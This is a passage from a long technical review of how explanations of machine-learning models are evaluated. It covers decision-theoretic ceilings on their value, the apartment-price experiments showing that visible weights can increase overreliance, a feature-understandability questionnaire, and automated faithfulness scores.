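The ceiling comes from an imaginary decision maker, the ideal Bayesian agent. This agent knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each state. It uses that knowledge to work out the probability of each state in the case at hand, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, its average score is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

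In words, take all the cases in which the information looks the same, find the action that pays best on average in those cases, and then average the resulting payoffs over all cases. Nobody who has only V can do better on average. Without any information about individual cases, the agent has to take one action for everybody, and its score is

R(∅) = max_a E[ u(a, s) ]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the payoff for no biopsy is 0.5. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.30 on average and ordering none would score 0.50, so R(∅) is 0.50. Suppose also that the agent can use the case data to identify a group of 300 patients, of whom 240 (80%) are ill. With these payoffs, a biopsy is better when the probability of disease is above 0.5. The agent therefore orders biopsies for this group and none for the other 700 patients, of whom only 60 are ill. It scores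 240 points from the biopsies that find disease and 350 from the 700 patients without biopsies, an average of 0.59 per patient.

### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value of explanation is the gap between these two scores:

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

The ceiling here is 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09. The explanation Z does not appear in the formula, so the value is the same for LIME, SHAP or any other method. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, stresses that this ceiling is a property of the task. If it is low, even perfect use of the case data would hardly improve decisions, and the task is poorly suited to testing any explanation of this kind.

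The human-complementary value takes account of what people already get from the data. If Aᴴ stands for the decisions they make without the explanation, it is

Δ_compl = R(Aᴴ, X) − R(Aᴴ)

This is the ideal agent's gain from seeing the case data when it already knows what the people decided. Suppose that doctors working alone order biopsies for 200 of the 1,000 patients, and that 150 of those (75%) are ill. The doctors score 0.55. If they know nothing beyond the case data, the ceiling stays at 0.59 and they can gain at most 0.04.

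The behavioral value is the effect that the explanation actually has on people:

Δ_behav = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

B is people's average score. Researchers estimate the difference with a randomised experiment. If doctors who see the explanation score 0.57, its behavioral value is 0.02. They would reach that score if, for example, they ordered 250 biopsies and found 195 ill patients.

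| Who decides | Biopsies per 1,000 patients | Ill patients found | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal agent without case data | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 200 | 150 | 0.55 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 250 | 195 | 0.57 |
| Ideal agent with case data | 300 | 240 | 0.59 |
| Someone who knows who is ill | 300 | 300 | 0.65 |

An improvement of 0.02 is half of what was available here, although it looks like a failure on its own. The designer can conclude from the remaining half that the case data still hold information the doctors are missing, so a better explanation or some training might help.

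The behavioral value can be negative, since an explanation can make decisions worse. It can also be larger than the human-complementary value. Suppose the doctors had ordered 200 biopsies and found only 80 ill patients, for a score of 0.48. An ideal agent who saw their choices would notice that most of the patients they picked were healthy, order no biopsies, and score 0.50. The human-complementary value would be 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09, but the doctors themselves could improve by 0.11, partly by correcting their own poor choices about whom to biopsy.

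*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar quantity for model predictions, the value of the prediction given what the person already knows. This value can be close to zero for an expert even when the model is useful to novices. A more accurate model may not help the expert either if the added accuracy comes from information the expert already has.

### Why an ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

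Guo and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

for any explanation Z that a program computes from the inputs and the prediction. Once the agent has the patient's data and the prediction, only one value of Z is possible, so seeing it cannot change the probability that the patient is ill. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, then the original signal is at least as good for every decision. Economists call the derived signal a "garbling" of the original. LIME's use of random samples does not get around this, because the randomness has no connection to the disease. The prediction itself is also a garbling when X contains all of the model's inputs, so an ideal agent with the patient's data has no use for the model either.

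Any benefit from such an explanation must therefore come from making up for human limits. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of decision maker an explanation could help. The first takes in the data only imprecisely, as a doctor might with a crowded chest X-ray, and benefits if the explanation is easier to use than the data. The second understands the data but chooses carelessly, perhaps from lack of time, and benefits if the explanation helps them tell when the prediction is right. Someone who knows nothing about how the data relate to the disease, or about how often the model is right, gains nothing from a list of feature scores because they can't judge whether the scores make sense. They would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

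Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people this kind of explanation assumes they are irrational. This seems too strong. Proposition 1 is correct, but the ideal agent knows the true frequencies exactly, and no doctor has enough experience to do that. A perfectly logical doctor who has treated a few hundred patients could still learn from a model trained on many thousands, and from an explanation of how it works, because both carry information about those other patients.

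### Estimates from real data

Guo and colleagues estimated the theoretic value on hospital records and chest X-rays from MIMIC, a public medical database. The unknown state was whether a patient had heart dysfunction. They determined this from two blood tests and used the same payoffs as in the biopsy example above. The value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline score, and they took this as a sign that explanations could help.

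Guo and colleagues also calculated how much an ideal agent would gain from seeing an explanation alone. It gained more from similar past cases than from LIME or SHAP scores, but the gain from every method was far below 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray. They warn that this ranking may not match the methods' usefulness in practice, since real doctors see the explanation alongside the patient's data. They also produced the "human" decisions by applying a simple rule to labels from radiology reports, so the example can't show how much an explanation would add to a radiologist's own judgement.

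Another weakness of comparing the gain with the baseline is that the percentage depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff in the invented biopsy example would change nobody's decision, but it would reduce the gain of 0.09 from 18% of the baseline to 6%. Comparing the gain with the improvement from perfect knowledge avoids this problem. Someone who knew which patients were ill would score 0.65, which is 0.15 above the baseline. The case data provide 0.09 of that 0.15, or 60%, and adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change this percentage.

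In a house-price example from the 2025 version of the paper, the human-complementary value is much smaller than the theoretic value. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material cut the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. Once the agent had people's own price estimates, the same facts cut its error by only 9 points. People had already used much of the information, so an explanation could help less than the first figure suggests.

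Whether these quantities predict what happens with real people is a separate question. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house but could make little use of two, which had meaningless names and altered scales. One model used all six features and the other used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature model would reduce the error of an ideal agent that already had people's guesses by 4.6 percentage points, and the four-feature model would reduce it by 2.0.

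One group of participants saw only the prediction, a second also saw SHAP scores, and a third saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features where the model had information that people's guesses lacked. Averaged over all three groups, the six-feature model cut people's errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96, with overlapping margins of error. Both figures exceed the human-complementary values because the ideal agent had already corrected for flaws in people's guesses. Among people who saw the highlights, the gap between the models was much larger, with reductions of 6.94 points for the six-feature model and 5.31 for the four-feature model. With the six-feature model, the highlights also reduced errors more than SHAP scores alone (5.88) or no explanation (5.96).

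In the experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, the six-feature model's advantage came entirely from the people who saw the highlights. If the three groups count equally, people who did not see the highlights improved by about 6.3 points with the four-feature model and 5.9 with the six-feature one. These averages support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the model with more complementary information helps people more. The human-complementary value could still be a ceiling that people approach only if something shows them where to look, but the result is a reason not to choose between models on that value alone. The researchers also created the difference between the models themselves by disguising two features, and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

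The same calculations can suggest what an explanation should point to. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had tried to spot faked videos. People's decisions captured about 15% of the available information when they worked alone and about 30% when they had seen a model's predictions, though the predictions themselves captured about 65%. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's decisions more than the model's predictions, which suggests that an explanation should draw viewers' attention to flickering.

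### Who chooses the payoff

The payoff for leaving a patient alone determines how likely disease must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. At 0.5, the doctor should order one if the patient is more likely ill than not. A patient who dreads a missed cancer might set the payoff at 0.05, and then everyone in the invented example should have a biopsy, including the group in which only 9% are ill. A patient who dreads the procedure might set it at 0.9, and then nobody should have one, because the chance of disease is only 80% even in the high-risk group. The theoretic value is zero for both patients, because the case data never change what they should do. Whoever sets the payoff therefore also determines whether an explanation could help.

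Guo and colleagues recognise that payoffs can be unclear, and mention that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. They therefore repeat the calculation over a range of payoffs. When there are two states, it is enough to check one simple payoff rule for each probability threshold between 0 and 1. If one source of information does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for everybody, whatever payoffs they use. For a single task, they suggest reporting the lowest value found at any threshold.

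This works better for comparing sources of information than for judging one task. The lowest value will be zero in the biopsy example, and in any task where the data never make a state nearly certain or nearly impossible, because at extreme enough thresholds the data shouldn't change anyone's decision. To get a useful answer, a researcher has to rule out some thresholds as unreasonable, which is again a choice about whose preferences count. Hullman concedes that the choice of decision problem remains subjective. But the framework requires researchers to write the choice down, so an applicant or patient who disagrees with it can at least see it and ask for the calculation to be redone.

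### Needs that fit no payoff

A reader of Hullman's blog post on explainable AI objected that subjecting somebody to an unexplained algorithm fails to respect them as a person, however good the decisions are. The reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it, the reason being that the physics department mistreats women. If told this, the student might enrol out of indignation. She would then be more likely to regret her choice, but she would be acting on something she cares about. Hullman replied that a fuller account of explanation should cover cases like this, where the researcher may have specified the decision problem wrongly. It would be difficult to include the student's indignation in the payoff, because she may not have known she had this reason to enrol until she read the explanation.

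The framework can accommodate learning more easily. A medical student may study explanations to get better at reading X-rays without them. A researcher could define the payoff as the student's score on later, unaided cases, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for homework hints. The framework can also score beliefs instead of actions. The doctor would state a probability of disease, which would be turned into a payoff by a proper scoring rule, under which nobody can expect to gain by misreporting what they believe. But this approach covers only learning that somebody can test, so it leaves out a scientist who studies a model hoping to find a question nobody has asked yet.

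Guo and colleagues accept that decision theory suits some choices badly, such as picking a start-up that may transform its industry, because past data contain little information about it. Felin, in *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, describes a wider class of decisions that are forward-looking and specific to one person, and that may require trying something out to produce new data. Goodman, in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses choices between options that are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A payoff function must rank such options or score them equally, and both would misdescribe the choice.

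These exceptions are awkward because the framework needs a stated goal, and according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, explanations matter most when people cannot fully state their goal. The framework fits best where someone can define success but individual cases are hard to judge, as in much medical diagnosis.

### Information that only the person has

If a doctor notices something in the examination room that no record contains, the ideal agent with the case data no longer sets the upper limit on performance. Guo and colleagues allow for this by treating the person's unaided decisions as another source of information, so Aᴴ appears in both terms of the human-complementary value.

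In the biopsy example, suppose 50 of the doctors' 200 biopsies went to patients who were low risk according to the case data, and 40 of those 50 were ill. An ideal agent who saw both the data and the doctors' choices would order biopsies for these 50 patients as well as for the 300 in the high-risk group, which would raise the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.605. Guo, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real chest X-rays. Each of the five image models they tested added information to the radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to each model.

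However, decisions reveal private knowledge only if people acted on it. If a doctor has a faint suspicion but doesn't order a biopsy, the yes-or-no decision doesn't record the suspicion. An explanation might lead the doctor to use it, for instance by showing that the model had no data on a symptom the doctor saw. Doctors could then exceed the estimated ceiling. Asking them for a probability, or using their written reports as Guo, Wu and colleagues did, captures more of what they know.

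### Images, text and faulty data

The ceiling is hard to estimate when every case is different. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that had memorised the data would match each image to its outcome and seem to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, trying groupings with dozens to hundreds of groups. For each grouping, they use one part of the data to estimate how often disease occurs in each group, then check the agent's score on another part. Among the groupings whose scores on the two parts differ by at most a small tolerance, such as 0.01, they keep the one with the highest score.

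Grouping discards detail, so the estimate can fall below the true ceiling. A low value might mean that the X-rays contain little information about the disease, or only that the grouping was poor. Doctors who see the original images could also exceed the estimated maximum. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using the grouped data in experiments too, and running the model and the explanation method on them. This keeps the comparison valid but makes the experiment less like the real job, in which radiologists read a particular patient's image.

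Any fault in the records also affects the ceiling. In Lipton's pneumonia example, an ideal agent working from the records would make the same mistake about asthma patients as the model did. An explanation that led doctors to notice the problem and override the model would lower their score on these records, so its behavioral value would be negative even though it might have saved lives.

### What participants need to know

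Measuring the behavioral value requires an experiment in which participants solve the same problem that the researchers score. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 set tasks with a right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions.

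In one of their invented examples, participants decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. They know that the model is right 80% of the time and that each bad choice costs them $0.50, but not how often flights are late. The model's stated confidence does not solve this problem, because it is unclear what that confidence is conditional on. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out when to follow the model, so the researchers could not justifiably say that people relied on it too much. The researchers could still say whether an explanation had changed how often people booked the right flights.

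Scoring is also a problem, because only 7 of the 39 studies analysed decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. If a study paid extra for avoiding one kind of error but then reported plain accuracy, people who sensibly followed the incentive would appear to have made mistakes. Hullman and colleagues also recommend judging a decision by what was best given the information available at the time, so taking an umbrella on a 70% forecast of rain is not a bad decision just because it stays dry.

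When participants do know the task, researchers can ask why they fall short of the ceiling. Participants may have started with a wrong idea of how common the disease is, misread the explanation, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or concluded correctly and then chosen the wrong action. Each error has a different remedy, and redesigning the explanation would help mainly with misreading. Asking for a probability as well as a decision helps to separate errors in choosing an action from the other three.

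A payoff set by researchers may not match people's own reasons for acting outside the laboratory. Some critics also worry that a fixed set of values narrows behaviour in harmful ways. Hullman and colleagues answer that participants given a vague task guess what the researchers want instead of acting on their real values. A researcher can study what people in a particular job care about, then use those priorities as the payoff in a later experiment.

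## Testing which design factors help people: the apartment-price experiments

If one group in an experiment uses a simple model with visible weights and another uses a complex hidden one, the two models will usually predict different things. Any difference between the groups could then come from the predictions instead of the presentation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem in their apartment-price experiments, published in final form in 2021. Apart from a comparison group without a model, everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices. The groups differed in how many input features the model used (two or eight) and whether people could see its weights. The team ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

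### Two models with the same predictions

The smaller model uses only the two most predictive features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model keeps these three numbers and adds weights for the other six features. Each model explains 82% of the variation in prices. The team chose the ordinary apartments in the experiments so that both models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

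In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned people to one of five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two.

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They first practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own price, and then learned what the apartment had sold for. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the selling price themselves.

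### The measures on one apartment

One test apartment had two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,170,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.2 million, and it sold for $1.25 million. Suppose someone first prices it at $800,000, guesses that the model will predict $1.1 million, and settles on $1 million after seeing the prediction.

- **Simulation error** is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's guess of that prediction, here $100,000. It scores forward simulation.
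- **Deviation** is the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final price, here $200,000.
- **Prediction error** is the distance between the actual selling price and the person's final price, here $250,000.
- **Weight of advice** is the distance from the first price to the final one, divided by the distance from the first price to the model's prediction. Here it is $200,000 / $400,000 = 0.5.

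(No real participant gave all of these answers, because the experiments asked different questions.)

Weight of advice can differ between two people with the same deviation. Someone who priced the apartment at $1 million and never changed their price would also deviate by $200,000, but their weight of advice would be 0. However, weight of advice is undefined when the first price equals the prediction, and it doesn't measure direction, so someone who dropped from $800,000 to $600,000 would also score 0.5.

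A small deviation is good when the model is more accurate than the person. It is bad when the model is badly wrong, so the team needed some apartments on which the model made large errors.

### The trap apartments

The team invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to exploit the models' large weight on bathrooms. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million, but would value the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. The apartment has no true price, but the team was confident that the models overpriced it.

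The other trap was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. The models valued it at about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. Both traps came last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### What the first two experiments found

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The table shows their average results on the ten ordinary apartments.

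| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People with the visible two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the design had no effect). The team had also expected them to follow the model more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Following the models more closely would have helped, because the models' own predictions were off by about $180,000 on average, a smaller error than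 any group's.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The team had hypothesized only that the groups would differ, but they suspected that visible weights would help people notice the mistake. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights also gave less accurate prices than those who did not (p < 0.001), and people without a model did better than people with one.

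The second experiment tested whether New York's unusual prices had confused people. The team divided all prices by ten, recruited 750 new participants, and this time predicted in advance that visible weights would make people worse at correcting the mistake. The visible two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, people again followed it no more closely (p = 0.63), and people who saw the weights again corrected less on the three-bathroom apartment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The harm is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The test statistics imply that showing the weights accounts for about 1% of the variation in how far people deviated from the model on that apartment in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second.

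In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The team had not planned this analysis, and the difference was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.30). Even in the first experiment, the extra confidence did not lead people to follow the model more.

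### Guessing before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's predictions and revised their prices, which allowed the team to calculate weight of advice. In a small trial, people had instead seen the model's predictions one apartment at a time. Those with the visible two-feature model soon made first guesses that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights, so the team collected all the first guesses in advance.

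The harm from visible weights disappeared in this experiment. People who saw them corrected the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment about as well as people who did not (p = 0.85). In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reported that people with visible weights corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments. That comparison is weak evidence that guessing first helps, because the experiments used different people and different training, and participants in the third experiment never had to guess the model's prediction.

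The planned test again found no significant difference in how closely participants followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Their average weights of advice were 0.64 and 0.60 (p = 0.21). A fifth group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely (0.61).

However, the planned test changes two factors at once, the number of features and the visibility of the weights. An analysis in the appendix separates them. People who saw the weights scored 0.64 with either model, while those who didn't see them scored 0.55 with two features and 0.60 with eight. The overall effect of visibility was significant (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, the same analysis applied to deviation found instead that people who saw the weights followed the model slightly less (p = 0.02). So the experiments do not show that visible weights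 have no effect on how closely people follow a model.

One possible reason for the reversal is that people in the first experiment had seen how accurate the model's predictions were for ten apartments. People in the third never saw a prediction next to a selling price, so the weights may have been their best evidence that the model was sensible. The experiments did not test this explanation, but *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* gives it some support. In its prediction task, interpretability produced no robust gain in trust, while telling people the outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect.

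### Pointing out the unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for why the harm disappeared. People who saw the weights may have had too much on the screen to notice a strange apartment, and guessing first would reduce that problem. Alternatively, people may have stuck too closely to a number already in front of them, which psychologists call anchoring. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess of the model's prediction. People who could simulate the model well would have made a high guess for the three-bathroom apartment and then stayed near it.

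The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed this anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. Everyone used the two-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden. For the strange apartments, half of the participants also saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The team added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.1 million.

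| Average price given | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible weights, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden weights, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights priced each apartment about $110,000 higher than people who did not (p < 0.001 for both). With the message, the gap was zero for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) and about $50,000 for the smaller one, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The message also lowered the prices given by people who did not see the weights, so it helped both groups.

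### Is information overload the cause?

The harm recurred without the simulation step, so anchoring on one's own guess of the prediction cannot fully explain it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as an explanation, in which a crowded display draws attention away from the apartment itself.

After seeing these results, the team returned to the first two experiments to compare the visible eight-feature model, which puts the most numbers on the screen, with the other three versions. People who had it were the worst at simulating the model, followed it least closely and gave the least accurate prices. These differences were significant in both experiments, but the team chose the comparison after looking at charts of the data. The differences in accuracy were also small. The largest gap between any two versions in the first experiment was $16,000, about 1% of the average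 selling price.

Some evidence also goes against the overload account. If extra numbers distract people, eight visible weights should do more harm on the trap apartment than two, but the team saw no strong effect of the number of features there, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment. Visible weights may instead act as a justification. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may accept three of them as a good reason for a high price. The message would weaken this effect too, since it told people to think again about the bathrooms. The experiments didn't record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, either of which could help to separate the two accounts.

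Both accounts lead to similar practical advice for designers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Only flagging has direct support from an experiment that varied it. But it requires software that can recognise unusual cases, whereas the researchers in the fourth experiment already knew which apartments were unusual.

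### A procedure to reuse

The experimental design could work for other models and other people. For example, a bank could use it to test whether its loan officers should see how much each factor contributed to an applicant's score.

1. Show every officer the same applications with the same scores, so that only the presentation can cause a difference.
2. Randomly assign officers to see the contributions or not. To test a second factor as well, such as the number of features, use every combination of the two and analyse each factor separately.
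3. Write down the hypotheses, the measures and the number of participants in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a small trial to choose a sample that would have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation.
4. Add some cases in which the model is badly wrong, such as an applicant whose debt appears twice in the file, and put them last. If the apartment experiments had used only ordinary apartments, visible weights would have looked almost harmless.
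5. Include a group without a model. This group showed that the model cut people's errors by nearly $100,000 on ordinary apartments and increased them on a strange one.

Measuring the direction of each deviation is also worthwhile. In the first three experiments, pricing the three-bathroom apartment at $1.7 million or at $1.3 million would have counted as the same $200,000 deviation from the model. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded whether each price was above or below the model's. They have published their data and code, so other researchers can try different measures on the same answers.

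Holding the predictions fixed has a drawback. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that the model ignored, and some may have distrusted it for that reason, not knowing that those facts would barely have improved it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes a design that gives people a real advantage over the model. Its participants priced houses with a model trained on sales in Ames, Iowa, after the researchers had removed the three features that individually best predicted the price, so participants could have had good reason to depart from the model.

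### How far the results reach

The participants were members of the public who received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of how accurate their prices were. A buyer about to spend $1.5 million would probably look more carefully at the bathrooms, and an estate agent might notice them at once. The models were also linear, with at most eight features. The results for hidden weights may apply to more complex models, since participants had no reason to think the hidden model was simple, but the results for visible weights may not, because nobody can show a user the weights of a large neural network in the same way.

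All the traps also used the same kind of mistake, one that anyone could spot from the apartment's description. Visible weights might help more with a mistake that shows up only in the weights, such as a model that raises the price for every extra day an apartment stays unsold. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the weights, and used it to build the traps. Seeing the weights helped them as developers but made the participants worse at catching the mistake, so conclusions from testing one group would have been wrong for the other.

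The second experiment repeats the main result, but the same team ran it. *(De)Noise* (2024) used the same apartments to study how to reduce inconsistency between people's judgements. Its participants tended to underestimate prices at first and to raise their estimates on review. In the traps, a low price for a three-bathroom apartment may therefore reflect a general habit of guessing low rather than show that someone noticed a mistake. Because participants were randomly assigned, this habit should be equally common in every group, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

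### Later studies of showing how a model works

Workplace evidence also suggests that showing people how a model works can backfire. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company. Employees who could look at how the model worked accepted fewer of its recommendations, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the working paper. One lesson the researchers drew is that people who see an algorithm's workings may overestimate how well they understand them. The problem at the fashion company was that people rejected advice, whereas the clearest harm in the apartment experiments was that people trusted a bad prediction too much.

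Prior beliefs may be part of the reason. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes another field experiment, in which feature-based explanations led to confirmation bias. It argues that people read such an explanation as a claim about causes and check it against what they already believe, so they become more or less confident in a prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If this is right, people who already doubted that bathrooms are worth so much would be less likely to be misled by the three bathrooms.

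*On Interpretability and Overreliance* compares decisions made with a black-box model and with interpretable ones, controlling for people's prior beliefs and calculating how much reliance would have been rational. Interpretable models could still lead people to rely on them too much, and the amount of overreliance varied between interpretable models. This supports the apartment result by a stricter standard, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had no rational benchmark and could only compare groups.

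Weights may also be a poor way to explain a model to the public. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house prices, salaries and energy use with several kinds of explanation. Some found linear regression reasonable, but less technical participants struggled with its abstract factors. When participants instead saw similar cases with the model's error on each, some noticed that the model had underestimated all of them and raised their own estimates. They found this much harder when the errors went in both directions. A model's record on similar cases gives people direct evidence about when to depart from its prediction, but the apartment experiments did not vary whether people saw one.

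### Whether people understand the input features

The apartment experiments used familiar inputs, such as the number of bathrooms, so participants could be expected to understand them. Many models use features that are harder to follow, or that engineers have rescaled to suit the training software. In a user study for *Pyreal* (2023), a system that translates explanations into more readable features, members of the public and people from the real-estate industry rated explanations in either the readable features or the ones the model used. A question about what made the untranslated explanations less useful invited complaints, but the complaints were strikingly similar, with 21 of the 23 people who commented having trouble understanding the features or their rescaled values.

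*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a questionnaire for measuring this problem before anyone builds a model. People rate statements about one feature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questionnaire has eight statements for numerical features, such as debt, and nine for categorical features, such as the type of degree a job applicant has.

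The researchers drafted the statements from earlier work and revised them with six experts, two small focus groups and 89 volunteers. They then recruited 1,440 adults in English-speaking countries, who each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The researchers used half of the participants' answers to find which statements went together and the other half to check the result. The statements fell into two groups. One covers whether people know what the feature is and how it is measured ("I know what this feature measures"), and the other covers whether it seems a sensible basis for the prediction ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). A model that treated both groups as a single quality fitted the answers much worse, so a feature can score well on one and badly on the other.

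The scale records what people think they understand, and nobody checked whether they were right. This matters if people overrate their understanding, as the fashion company study suggests. A short quiz on what a value of the feature means would be a useful check. The second group of statements also mixes understanding with fairness, because it includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". A loan applicant who understands exactly why a bank uses postcodes but thinks it unfair would get a lower score for understanding. When a focus group member suggested rating fairness, Rossberg and colleagues decided that it was not part of understanding, but this statement remained in the final scale. Researchers who use the scale should therefore report the two groups of statements separately.

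A high score also does not mean that people will catch a model's mistakes. The number of bathrooms would presumably score near the top of the scale, yet it was the feature that misled people in the apartment experiments. The scale is better suited to ruling out features that people cannot follow at all.

The same team tried using the scores to build a model in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). They collected scores for the features in two datasets, wrote an algorithm to select features that are both understandable and informative, and trained a model on them. When people rated explanations one at a time, they rated this model's explanations higher on average than the alternatives, but the difference was not statistically significant.

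## Using automated scores, prediction tasks and simulated users in place of real ones

The four apartment-price experiments took 3,800 members of the public, who are the easiest people to recruit. Most papers on explainability don't report testing explanations on anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) reported a study with people. They searched for wording that suggested human participants, so they may have missed some studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher but still low share, 11%, at leading conferences.

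Cost is only part of the reason researchers use substitutes for real users. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, paid online workers $1.40 each and estimated that testing one explanation method on one task costs about $50. Professionals are much harder to recruit. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a study with five anaesthetists of a system that warns of low blood oxygen during surgery. The study compared doctors using the whole system with doctors working alone, so it didn't measure how much the explanations added to the predictions.

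Researchers therefore use cheaper, faster substitutes for real users. Each one rests on an assumption about those users, and some researchers have tested these assumptions.

### Automated faithfulness scores

A computer can score an explanation's faithfulness without any users. In a deletion test, software removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records how much the model's output changes. Suppose a model classifies a photo as a husky with 90% confidence. If blanking out the tenth of the pixels that one explanation ranks highest cuts the confidence to 30%, and doing the same for a second explanation cuts it only to 70%, the first explanation gets the better score.

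However, a photo full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall just because the image is strange. A variant called ROAR deals with this by retraining the model after each removal. The score also depends on what fills the holes. Some explanation methods compare the photo with a blank image, and they have an advantage if the test fills the holes with the same kind of blank.

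The other common approach measures overlap with a known answer. Researchers create data in which a planted feature decides the correct label, train a model on it, and check how much of the explanation's highlighted area falls on that feature. This assumes that the model learned to use the planted feature. If the model learned to use something else, a correct explanation would get a bad score.

### Changing only the faithfulness

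Researchers who report these scores usually assume that more faithful explanations help users more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the faithfulness of an explanation.

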